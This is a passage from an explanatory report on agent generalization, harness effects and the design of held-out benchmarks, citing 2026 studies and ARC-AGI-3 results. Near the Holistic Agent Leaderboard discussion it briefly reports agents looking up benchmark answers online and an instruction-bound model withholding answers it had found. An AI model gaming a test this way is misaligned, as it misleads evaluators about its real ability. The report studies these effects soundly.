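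None of the test domains was part of the training, but some were close to it. The team took many of the training themes from real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and the database test comes from MCP-Mark, a benchmark of work on such servers. Within MCP-Mark, the 8-billion-parameter model gained most on the database tasks, where its score rose from 4.8% to 19.1%. Its score for controlling a web browser stayed at 4.0%. On one set of simple tool calls in another benchmark, its score fell from 90.2% to 83.3%. Similarity to the training environments seems to explain part of the pattern, though the model also improved on software engineering tests, which are much less like database work.

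The number of training environments is a poor predictor of performance when the environments come from different projects. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on only 85 environments and compared them with published models from two other projects, EnvScaler and AWM. The table gives the models' overall averages across four tool-use benchmarks.

| Training set | Environments | Training tasks | 4B model | 8B model |
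|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

Training on the largest collection made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse. The projects also differ in training methods and task quality, so the table does not show that fewer environments are better. Within their own collection, Xu and colleagues found that scores on multi-turn tool use rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. They interpret the smaller gain from the last increase as diminishing returns, but that increase added only 10 environments, while the previous one added 25.

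Training can also lower scores on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the 8-billion-parameter EnvFactory model improved on airline requests but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on telecom requests. The whole drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning that followed recovered less than a point. The Agent-World model, which also started from Qwen3-8B, rose from 18.0% to 50.9% on the same telecom tasks. Differences in testing may explain some of this contrast, because the two teams also got very different telecom scores for EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model, 15.8% and 32.7%.

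### One mixed agent against several specialists

Counting environments does not show which ones help each other. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can read images, on each of six short puzzles, and another copy on all six. The puzzles included a small sudoku, counting rectangles and rotating a grid of numbers. They then repeated the experiment with the puzzles presented as images instead of text. The first three rows below are averages calculated from their two transfer matrices.

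| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain on the training puzzle (points) | +23.9 | +26.3 |
| Mean change on the other puzzles (points) | +4.3 | +3.8 |
| The same, without transfer between rotation and spiral | +3.3 | +2.3 |
| Mean score of the six specialists (%) | 70.4 | 48.4 |
| Mean score of the one mixed agent (%) | 69.5 | 43.2 |

The average change on other puzzles is close to the 3.4 points in Xi's matrix. Much of it comes from one pair of puzzles, rotating a grid and reading it in a spiral, which both require the agent to track where each number goes. With images, training on spirals raised the rotation score from 25.0% to 47.3%, slightly more than training on rotation itself did. In 15 of the 60 held-out cells, training on another puzzle lowered the score.

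When the puzzles were presented as text, one agent trained on all six did almost as well as six specialists. Every training run used 7,680 examples, so the mixed agent would have had only about a sixth as much practice on each puzzle as its specialist. When the puzzles were presented as images, the mixed agent did worse than the specialists on every puzzle, scoring 59.1% on sudoku against 72.9%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between environments. They compared gradients, the directions in which training on each puzzle pushes the model's parameters, and found more pairs pointing in opposite directions with images than with text. Reading images may also take more practice than the mixed agent got. As with Xi's mixture of five environments, no puzzle was left out of training to test transfer from the mixture.

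### Variety, quantity and the choice of environments

Zhu and colleagues randomly set aside 30 of 200 image-based environments to test separately, then trained on growing numbers of the rest, with 256 examples from each. Success in the unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each added environment also added examples, so success fell even as both the variety and quantity of training data increased.

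They then tried to choose a better mixture. GPT-5 split recorded attempts in each environment into small abilities, such as identifying the target position, which gave a list of 72 core abilities across the pool. A selection program added one environment at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

gain = new abilities covered − redundancy − conflict.

Redundancy is the candidate's greatest similarity to any environment already in the set. Conflict is the largest value of max(0, −cos(g, g′)), where g is the candidate's gradient and g′ is the gradient of an environment already in the set. Conflict is positive only when the two gradients push the model in opposing directions. The program stopped when the set reached 30 environments. The table shows how the resulting models did in the 30 unseen environments, 20 of which require a single answer and 10 of which require a series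 of actions.

| Training environments | Examples | Single answer | Series of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 7,680 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | about 43,500 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 random, spread over human-made categories | 7,680 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 with the most varied descriptions | 7,680 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| 30 with the most varied code | 7,680 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 7,680 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

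The last column, which covers tasks that take a series of actions, matters most for agents. Most of these mixtures left the model's score there about the same or slightly lower. The 30 environments chosen by ability did better, and matched or beat all 170 with less than a fifth of the data. Their advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the list of abilities to cover came from all 200 environments, including the 30 used for testing. Without the conflict term, the selection scored only 6.8 in the last column.

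Experiments on programming problems most clearly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, found that 81,000 real coding problems were hardly more useful than 25,000. They then compared two sets of 20,000 synthetic problems. In one set, every problem was to write a program that fits given examples. The other had 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three others: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

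The model trained on the varied set did significantly better on mathematics, which neither set contained. On coding contests, it was slightly less likely to be right on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Because the quantity was fixed, the difference must come from variety. Similarity between the training tasks and mathematics may be part of the reason, since working out a program's output step by step is a lot like doing a calculation. The test problems also had a single answer and didn't require acting in an environment.

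A developer can also adjust the mixture of tasks during training. XLand generated new games to suit the agent's current ability, and Stooke and colleagues found this much better than drawing games at random. The Agent-World team used a language model to analyze a trained agent's failures and create more tasks like the ones the agent had failed. Two rounds of this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's database score from 29.5% to 38.1% and its average on a broad tool-use benchmark from 52.4% to 55.8%. Each round also added training, so some of the gain may not come from the targeting.

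### Training on professional tasks

The experiment closest to the work businesses want agents to do comes from Mercor, which sells expert-made training data to AI developers. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Mercor further trained GLM-4.7, an open model, on its own tasks in law, consulting and corporate finance. Mercor then tested the resulting model, AC-Small, on three benchmarks that were not part of the training.

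| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathalon | Long tasks across 32 software applications | 26.5% | 34.6% | 3 |
| APEX | Professional questions with all files supplied and no tools | 52.5% | 58.2% | 8 per task |
| GDPval | Professional work in 44 occupations, share of wins and ties | 55.0% | 62.7% | 1 |

Scores on two general benchmarks of difficult academic questions stayed flat. This is evidence against a general rise in ability, and suggests that the model learned something about carrying out professional tasks. The GDPval result is the most relevant to real work, but it comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7 points another run would reproduce. APEX is Mercor's own benchmark, and probably has more in common with the training tasks than its different format suggests.

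Within APEX, the gains were largest in medicine and law. The training data included no medicine. It did include finance, where the score fell slightly, within the margin of error. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better working habits. In one diagnostic write-up, the original model named the right categories of test but left out important details that AC-Small included, such as taking biopsies during a colonoscopy. If a benchmark awards marks for each required detail, a habit of writing complete answers will raise scores in every field, even if the model knows no more about any of them. That would be real transfer, and useful to a client, but it would help little with tasks where the model lacks the knowledge.

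Robinson concludes that models will become more useful as expert data spreads across the economy, which is also an argument for buying Mercor's product. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same amount of other data, so it cannot show that the expert tasks made the difference.

### Why broad practice might help

One explanation is that different tasks share sub-skills. The rotation and spiral puzzles are a clear case, and so is a test in which Gato had to stack a blue block on a green one after only seeing robots stack red on blue. After 500 demonstrations of the new task, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model trained only on those demonstrations. Zhu's selection experiment also supports this explanation, because choosing environments by the abilities they require worked better than choosing them by their descriptions or code. If so, training helps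 with a new task only to the extent that the tasks share skills, which is consistent with Gato's failure to gain anything on Boxing.

Varied practice may also remove shortcuts. An agent that always meets the same levels can memorise the moves, but with 10,000 levels it does better to learn the game. Procgen gives the strongest evidence, since it kept the amount of practice constant. Sancaktar and colleagues saw something similar in a language model, which overfit to easy questions when trained on one kind of problem but not when trained on four. However, varied practice won't remove a shortcut that works in every training environment, such as relying on a list of permitted actions.

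Training on many tasks may also teach agents how to explore. Stooke and colleagues saw their XLand agent try one thing after another until it reached a state that satisfied its goal, and then stop. It could not see its reward, so it had to recognise success. This behaviour would be useful in almost any new game, but the observation alone does not prove that the behaviour caused the high scores.

*AgentRefine* (2025) tests this more directly with language-model agents. Its training examples include mistakes followed by corrections. When the researchers stopped the model from learning from the corrections, its score in SciWorld, a held-out environment, dropped by about 43%. The change also left the model with less text to learn from, which may account for some of the drop. AgentRefine did better than other methods on held-out tasks but did not beat agents trained in the test environment.

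## How the harness enters an agent's score

A new task often comes with a new harness, and an agent that has all the knowledge the task requires can still fail because of the harness. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish task competence, the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a task, from interface competence, the ability to carry out the solution through a particular harness. A score mixes the two. If the BabyAI agent did come to depend on lists of available actions, it lacked interface competence in WebShop.

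As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can work out a share t of the tasks in a test and manages to carry out a share u of those solutions. Its score is then

S = t × u.

An agent that can solve 90% of the tasks but mishandles most of its tool calls might score 36% (0.9 × 0.4). An agent that handles its tools well but can solve only 40% of the tasks might get the same score (0.4 × 0.9). An ideal harness would raise the first agent's score to 90% but the second's only to 40%, and the original 36% doesn't show which kind of agent was tested.

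### The same model in different harnesses

Lee and colleagues used four benchmarks. MedAgentBench has requests about patient records on a hospital server, Reasoning Gym has computer-generated reasoning problems, AppWorld has errands in simulated apps, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, in one turn or several. Some of the harnesses are complete agent programs, such as Terminus-2, which types commands into a terminal. Others differ in little more than notation. In the multi-turn BFCL tests, an agent writes the same function call in the model's built-in format, in JSON, as a line of Python or between XML tags, depending on the harness.

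Before training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, completed 4% to 5% of the MedAgentBench tasks through the Terminus-2 harness, 24% with built-in tool calls, 36% with the benchmark's own text commands and 49% with XML. Gemma-3-4B solved 16% of the easier Reasoning Gym problems in one harness and none in two others, so even a score of zero may be weak evidence of what a model knows.

Harnesses also differ in which tasks they suit. Qwen3-4B solved 46 MedAgentBench tasks in at least one of three harnesses, but failed eight of them in the strongest harness. In AppWorld, Qwen3-32B failed 40 of the 89 tasks it had solved in at least one harness when it used the strongest one. Some of this is probably luck, because Qwen3-4B had only four attempts per task in each harness and Qwen3-32B had only one. But the results suggest that the share u in the formula depends on the task as well as the harness.

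### Training in one harness or three

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B by distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a small model imitates a larger one. They used successful attempts by Qwen3-32B as training examples. Each "specialist" model trained on attempts from one harness, while another model trained on attempts from three. The table shows success rates in a fourth harness that none of them had trained in, averaged over four training runs, except for single-turn BFCL, which had one.

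| Benchmark | Before training | Worst specialist | Best specialist | Trained in three harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 49.0 | 28.5 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| AppWorld | 4.5 | 3.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| BFCL, single-turn | 86.2 | 21.4 | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 20.6 | 1.3 | 17.8 | 20.5 |
| Reasoning Gym, easier | 20.8 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 13.1 |
| Reasoning Gym, harder | 17.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

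The clearest damage came from changing the format of tool calls. In multi-turn BFCL, training the student model on built-in tool calls raised its success rate with that format from 44.6% to 53.8% but lowered its success rate with JSON from 33.5% to 0.1%. The functions and tasks were the same, so the student is very unlikely to have lost the ability to solve them.

Training in three harnesses prevented the worst collapses, but scores were clearly higher than the untrained model's only on MedAgentBench and AppWorld. They barely changed in the two BFCL rows and fell in both Reasoning Gym rows. Gemma-3-4B did even worse on the easier Reasoning Gym problems, where the same training lowered its held-out score from 16.4% to zero. Training in several harnesses can therefore limit losses in other harnesses, but it doesn't always do so.

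The three-harness student also had more training examples than the specialists, which accounts for part of its lead. Lee and colleagues cut its MedAgentBench training set to 108 examples, the same number that one of the specialists had. In that specialist's own harness, the student then scored 43.8% or 54.5%, depending on how they picked the examples, and the specialist scored 47.3%. But in Terminus-2, the student scored 16% to 18% and the specialist scored 4%.

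### Practising the interface alone

Lee and colleagues devised "harness rehearsal" to separate the two competences more directly. The instructions include the solution, and the model only has to carry it out. In Reasoning Gym, for example, it copies a supplied answer into a file. They compared harness rehearsal, ordinary task practice in other harnesses, and the two combined. The table gives success rates in the target harness, averaged over four training runs.

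| Benchmark and target harness | Before training | Task practice elsewhere | Rehearsal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, built-in tool calls | 44.6 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 40.5 |
| Reasoning Gym easier, Terminus-2 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 39.1 |
| Reasoning Gym harder, Terminus-2 | 16.4 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 28.8 |

In each row, the combination did much better than either kind of practice alone. While practicing in other harnesses, the students had learned something about the tasks that they could use once they could operate the target harness. In the BFCL row, however, most of the jump from 12.8% to 56.8% reversed a drop that the task practice had caused. In the lowest-scoring runs, students wrote about 40% of their turns in the JSON or Python notation they had just learned.

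The rehearsals covered only four of MedAgentBench's ten task types. On the other six, rehearsal plus task practice reached 42.2%, compared with 8.5% for task practice alone, so knowledge of the tasks leaked through the rehearsals is unlikely to explain that gain. When the target was built-in tool calls on the same benchmark, rehearsal alone raised success from 24.3% to 39.6% and adding task practice brought no further gain, so the model evidently already had the skills for many of those tasks.

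Three annotators, who did not know how each agent had been trained, also sorted 100 failed attempts by cause. In multi-turn BFCL, they attributed 94% of the failures after task practice alone to the interface, compared with 25% after task practice combined with rehearsal. On MedAgentBench, the shares were 86% and 92%. Agents failed less often on MedAgentBench after rehearsal, but trouble with the harness still caused most of the remaining failures.

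### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning in a single harness did much less harm than distillation. On the easier Reasoning Gym problems, distillation through Terminus-2 cut success in the held-out harness from 20.8% to 2.4%, while reinforcement learning through Terminus-2 left it at 22.0%. When a student already distilled in three harnesses was then trained with reinforcement learning in the same three, its success on MedAgentBench rose from 56.4% to 85.7% with built-in tool calls and by about six points in the held-out harness. On Reasoning Gym, its scores in the held-out harness barely moved, so the added training did not recover what distillation had lost.

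The comparison fits the earlier finding of Huan and colleagues that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point. But distillation here also used a learning rate ten times higher, and it trained the student to reproduce all the text in each recorded attempt, including the harness's replies, while reinforcement learning trained the model only on what it wrote itself. Distillation with a lower learning rate and no training on the harness's replies might have done less damage.

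### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Frontier models have interface problems too. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Its scores take account of how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so they are not simply the share of games won. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in its *Results* table. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

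ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups and gives fuller results for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest level and 17.5% at the "low" level. The gap between harnesses was 36 points at the highest level and 80 at the "low" level, so no fixed correction would convert one harness's scores into the other's.

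GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% at learning new games when it had to decide what to write down and work from those notes, and 100% when its own reasoning was still available. Since the adapter supplies no information about the games, the higher score is good evidence that the model can work out their rules. The lower score is evidence about a narrower ability, which would matter to anyone whose software also discards the model's reasoning.

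OpenAI reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

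A change of harness can also look like progress in the model. ARC Prize's table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, without naming the harness. The lower score comes from the official harness that OpenAI criticised, and the higher one from the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is a fairer comparison, and it reduces the improvement from 92 points to about 55. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role.

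### A common harness or the best one for each model

Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. A tester who uses one harness h₀ for every model reports S(m, h₀). A tester who lets each developer choose the harness reports a score close to the maximum of S(m, h) over all harnesses h.

A common harness shows which model does better under one specified set of conditions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But the same conditions may suit some models better than others. In Lee's MedAgentBench results, untrained Qwen3-4B beat untrained Gemma-3-4B by 34 points with XML and trailed it by two with built-in tool calls. Testing with only one of those formats would have shown either a large difference or almost none.

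Testing each model with its best harness shows what the model can do when it is set up well. This is closer to what a customer gets from a developer's own product. It also rewards developers for effort spent on the harness, and if they try many versions on the test itself and report the best result, the score will be too high by chance alone.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%. The table doesn't list which harness Claude used for that result, though it was presumably the adapter. A two-point lead this close to the maximum also means little. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with labels, which is sensible because the figures mislead only when readers confuse them.

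In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. They argue that the harness, which they call a scaffold, strongly affects both accuracy and cost. This makes earlier scores hard to compare across capabilities, because the team found that only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of their models in the same harness.

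Most of Kapoor and colleagues' own tests used scaffolds built for the benchmark, such as a special command line for editing code. This allows a fair comparison of two models on coding, but not of one model's coding with its web navigation, because the scaffold changes along with the task. The invented agent's 78% for coding and 64% for web search could differ for the same reason. They also built a generalist scaffold and used it on three of the benchmarks, so the scaffold is the same across those results.

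The team's records of what the agents did showed other effects of the setup. Some agents with web access looked up the benchmark's answers online. An instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even when it had found the information it needed. The team discovered only after paying for the runs that one customer-service scaffold had leaked data, which invalidated its results. Running every model in that scaffold would have made the comparison uniform, but the scores would still have been invalid.

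*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) goes further towards a common interface by connecting several benchmarks to one host program through the Model Context Protocol. Tool calls therefore have the same format in coding and search, and the agent sees the tools for all the benchmarks on every task. But the agent must also pick the right tools from a long list, so a low score may reflect trouble choosing tools as well as trouble with the task.

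The company with the month-end accounts wants S(m, h) for its own accounting software, and neither reporting policy provides it. The company could use Lee's rehearsal as a test. If the agent receives the exact ledger entry for the £50 bank fee and still fails to record it, the problem is in the interface, and a better harness may fix it. If the agent records the entry correctly but can't find the fee when working alone, changing the format of its tool calls is unlikely to help.

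## How to design a test on held-out tasks

After choosing a harness, a tester has to decide how much the test tasks should differ from the agent's training tasks. Suppose a developer trains a bookkeeping agent on the accounts of 20 invented companies, with no legal work and no web search. The table shows five ways to test this agent on held-out tasks. Here, a domain is a field of work, such as accounting, that can contain many environments.

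| What the tester holds out | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | New transactions at the same 20 companies | The agent learned more than the answers to its training tasks |
| Environments | New companies with different accounting software | It can keep books in a setting where it has not practised |
| A whole domain | Checking contracts for a law firm | It can also work in a field outside its training |
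| A whole capability | Finding facts on the web | It can do a kind of task that its training left out |
| Everything written before a certain date | Reconciliations written after training ended | It did not learn these particular answers in training |

The first four rows run roughly from the easiest test to the hardest. The date is a separate safeguard that a tester can add to any of them. A reconciliation written yesterday for one of the 20 companies is new, but it resembles the training tasks as closely as an old one does. None of these results alone proves transfer, because the underlying model may have been able to check contracts before it learned any bookkeeping. To show transfer, the tester also needs the model's score from before the training.

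A good result at one level is weak evidence of a good result at the next. In Xi's experiments, training on the easier half of WebShop carried over well to the harder half, but training in WebShop helped little in other environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* notes that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from unseen tasks in familiar settings. It counts even a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as staying in a familiar setting, though other researchers might call eBay a new environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating training and test data by environment as well as by task, ideally testing on different websites and types of task.

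### Task clusters and levels of generality

Researchers were already defining unseen tasks before language-model agents became common. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which they named FLAN, to follow written instructions. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis, or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Some earlier work counted a task as unseen as long as its own dataset was left out of training. Wei and colleagues left out the task's entire cluster, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested inference, they also left out the paraphrasing cluster because the two types of task are similar.

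FLAN did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw any worked examples. That count is slightly inflated because Wei and colleagues used some labelled data from the held-out tasks. Where a dataset had a separate set of labelled examples, they chose the instruction wording that worked best on it. Compared with the same model before instruction training, FLAN improved on only three of seven tasks that mostly involved finishing a sentence.

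The strict definition also revealed a failure that a weaker test could have missed. Instruction training lowered the average score on held-out clusters in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but raised it in the two largest models. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity. They also acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective. This problem is worse for a test that holds out a whole capability, such as planning, because almost any long task involves some planning.

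*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more a benchmark's held-out tasks should differ from its training tasks. The paper defines four levels of generality and checks 17 agent benchmarks against them.

| Intended scope of the benchmark | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that complied |
|---|---|---|
| One task, fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
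| One task, changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose designers only said they intended to add one. Many benchmarks did not state their scope, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess it. The count dates from 2024, and newer benchmarks may do better.

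Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. An agent called STeP ranked first with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written rules for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For instance, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This suited the developers' purpose, which was to automate a fixed set of known tasks. But a company looking for an agent to use on other websites would have learned very little from the score. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP would have scored far lower on websites it had no rules for, though they did not test this.

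### Why the number of domains matters more than the number of questions

An agent does better in some domains than in others, so its score on a general test depends partly on which domains the designer happened to include. Let p be the agent's overall success rate and V the variance of its true success rate between domains. If a test has N questions spread evenly over D domains, the squared standard error of the score is about

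SE² ≈ V/D + p(1 − p)/N.

The first term comes from the choice of domains, and the second comes from the choice of questions and random variation between attempts. Adding questions shrinks only the second term.

Take an agent that succeeds half the time, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between domains, so that V = 0.12² = 0.0144. Two tests with 1,000 questions each then have very different errors:

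- 4 domains of 250 questions: √(0.0144/4 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points
- 20 domains of 50 questions: √(0.0144/20 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The usual formula, which ignores domains, gives an error of 1.6 points for both tests. Even with a million questions, the first test would have an error of 6.0 points.

The assumed 12 points lies between the figures from two sets of results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in 12 Python projects. Differences between projects typically accounted for 3.4% of the variance in results, which for an agent with a 50% success rate means a standard deviation of about 9 points. Those projects share one domain and programming language. Across the five environments in Xi's matrix, the larger model's scores before training had a standard deviation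 of about 17 points, although the environments do not all score results the same way.

Qiu also measured how much precision a test loses when its questions come from fewer sources. The questions were school mathematics problems, many of which were variants of the same template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score between draws of the test was 2.7 points. With the number of problems still at 100, it rose to 3.9 points with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. The effect was smaller in SWE-bench, where tasks from one project have less in common. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about the same precision as 26 random ones.

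Agent benchmarks often have many tasks but few domains. *ClawsBench* (2026) lists 2,294 tasks in 12 domains for the original SWE-bench, and 1,266 tasks in one domain for the search benchmark BrowseComp. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer test of web agents, has 300 tasks in 20 applications. With the success rate and variance assumed above, its standard error would be 3.9 points. The original WebArena's would be 5.2 points, even though it has well over twice as many tasks, because they cover only six websites.

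The number of scoring criteria can be even more misleading than the number of tasks. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes 32 everyday projects with an average of 195 criteria each, or more than 6,000 in total. But later steps in a project depend on earlier decisions, so one early mistake can make an agent fail many criteria. The best agent fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks and none of the projects. Agents also did substantially worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks alone, so success on short unseen tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones.

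The standard remedy for grouped questions is clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group vary together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied them to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, which raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The method needs many groups, however, because a test with four domains contains very little information about how much domains differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual confidence intervals can fail on small tests even with this correction. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects.

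A tester can instead estimate V from other agents' results. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench to predict how much a typical new submission's score would vary on tests drawn from two or more projects, relative to a random draw of tasks. The predictions were within 3% of the measured values. Individual submissions differed a good deal, so this method is more useful for planning a test than for putting an exact margin of error on one agent's score.

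Having few domains is less of a problem when the aim is to compare two agents. If both take the same test, a domain that is hard for both lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question. V is then the variance across domains of the gap between the agents' scores, which is small unless the agents are good at different things. Adding questions also doesn't remove every error from a comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that when a language model marks the test, any bias towards one system's answers remains however many questions the test has.

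All these calculations assume that the designer drew the domains at random from the tasks of interest. A test on twenty software projects can precisely estimate how well an agent fixes bugs, but it doesn't measure how well the agent does bookkeeping. The sampling rule also affects scores within a single benchmark. When Qiu gave every eligible SWE-bench project the same chance of selection regardless of its size, the average score was three to four points below the score on the whole benchmark. Repeating the draw would not remove that bias.

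Nobody has a complete list of the tasks people want agents to do, so designers choose domains by judgement and convenience. They can at least say which tasks the score is meant to represent. The company with the month-end accounts only needs to know how well an agent handles its own books, so a test on its past reconciliations has no error from the choice of company. *APEX-Accounting* has 160 tasks but only ten fictional companies, so the choice of companies could make its scores a less accurate measure of accounting in general.

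### How a held-out set stops being held out

Test answers can reach an agent during training or during the test itself, as when agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard looked them up online. In Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read, without internet access or the original source code. These restrictions guard against leaks during the test, but the programs are open-source projects, including well-known ones such as SQLite. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 replacement tasks, acknowledges that models may have trained on some of this public code. Vetto argues that a model which has seen the code cannot necessarily recall it from the program's behaviour. That is plausible, but testing it would require unpublished programs of similar difficulty.

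Leaks can also come through a shared source. In Qiu's first analysis, the prediction data and the held-out data shared no templates, but most of the original questions behind the prediction templates were also in the held-out data, under other templates. When Qiu repeated the analysis with the questions separated too, predictions about single attempts barely changed. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 80% to 76% on the tests with the fewest templates. The leak had little effect here, but it might have had more if a model had been trained on the shared questions.

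Training on tasks similar to the test can raise a score much more than training on other tasks, even if no answers leak. In Xi's matrix, agents gained about twelve times as much from training in the test environment as from training elsewhere. A developer who builds a close imitation of a popular benchmark could get much of that larger gain without seeing a test question. The score would then be closer to a held-in score, even if it is labeled held-out.

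Repeatedly selecting the best-scoring version of an agent inflates its score even when the agent learns nothing. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions, and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 4.6 points above their true level. Kapoor and colleagues found that many published scores were higher than the best of their own five attempts to reproduce them. Selection is one possible reason, but they also found marking errors and developers who had dropped some tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* avoids picking a lucky version by averaging the last four saved versions from each training run and repeating every run three times.

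Wei and colleagues could apply their strict definition because they chose FLAN's instruction data themselves. The web text from FLAN's earlier training might still have included test examples, but they checked and found no evidence that such overlap had substantially affected the results. Outside testers rarely know what a commercial model's training contained, so they can show that a question is new but usually can't show that the model wasn't trained on that type of task.

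Keeping a test private prevents developers from writing rules for its tasks and makes it much less likely that the answers will end up in training data. Developers can still practise on similar tasks, and if they can submit many versions of an agent and see every score, they can still choose the version that scores best. Tasks written after training rule out memorised answers, even when the developer discloses nothing about the training data, but a new task in a familiar format still favours agents that have practised that format. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so testers should run some of the same agents on both sets before they interpret a change in scores.

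The content of a test on live websites updates on its own, but *WebArena-Pro* points out that nobody can reproduce the results because pages and data change between runs. Kapoor and colleagues want tests to include such changes, because an agent that fails whenever a website changes its layout is not very useful. Testing every agent on the same sequence of dated copies of each website would meet both demands.

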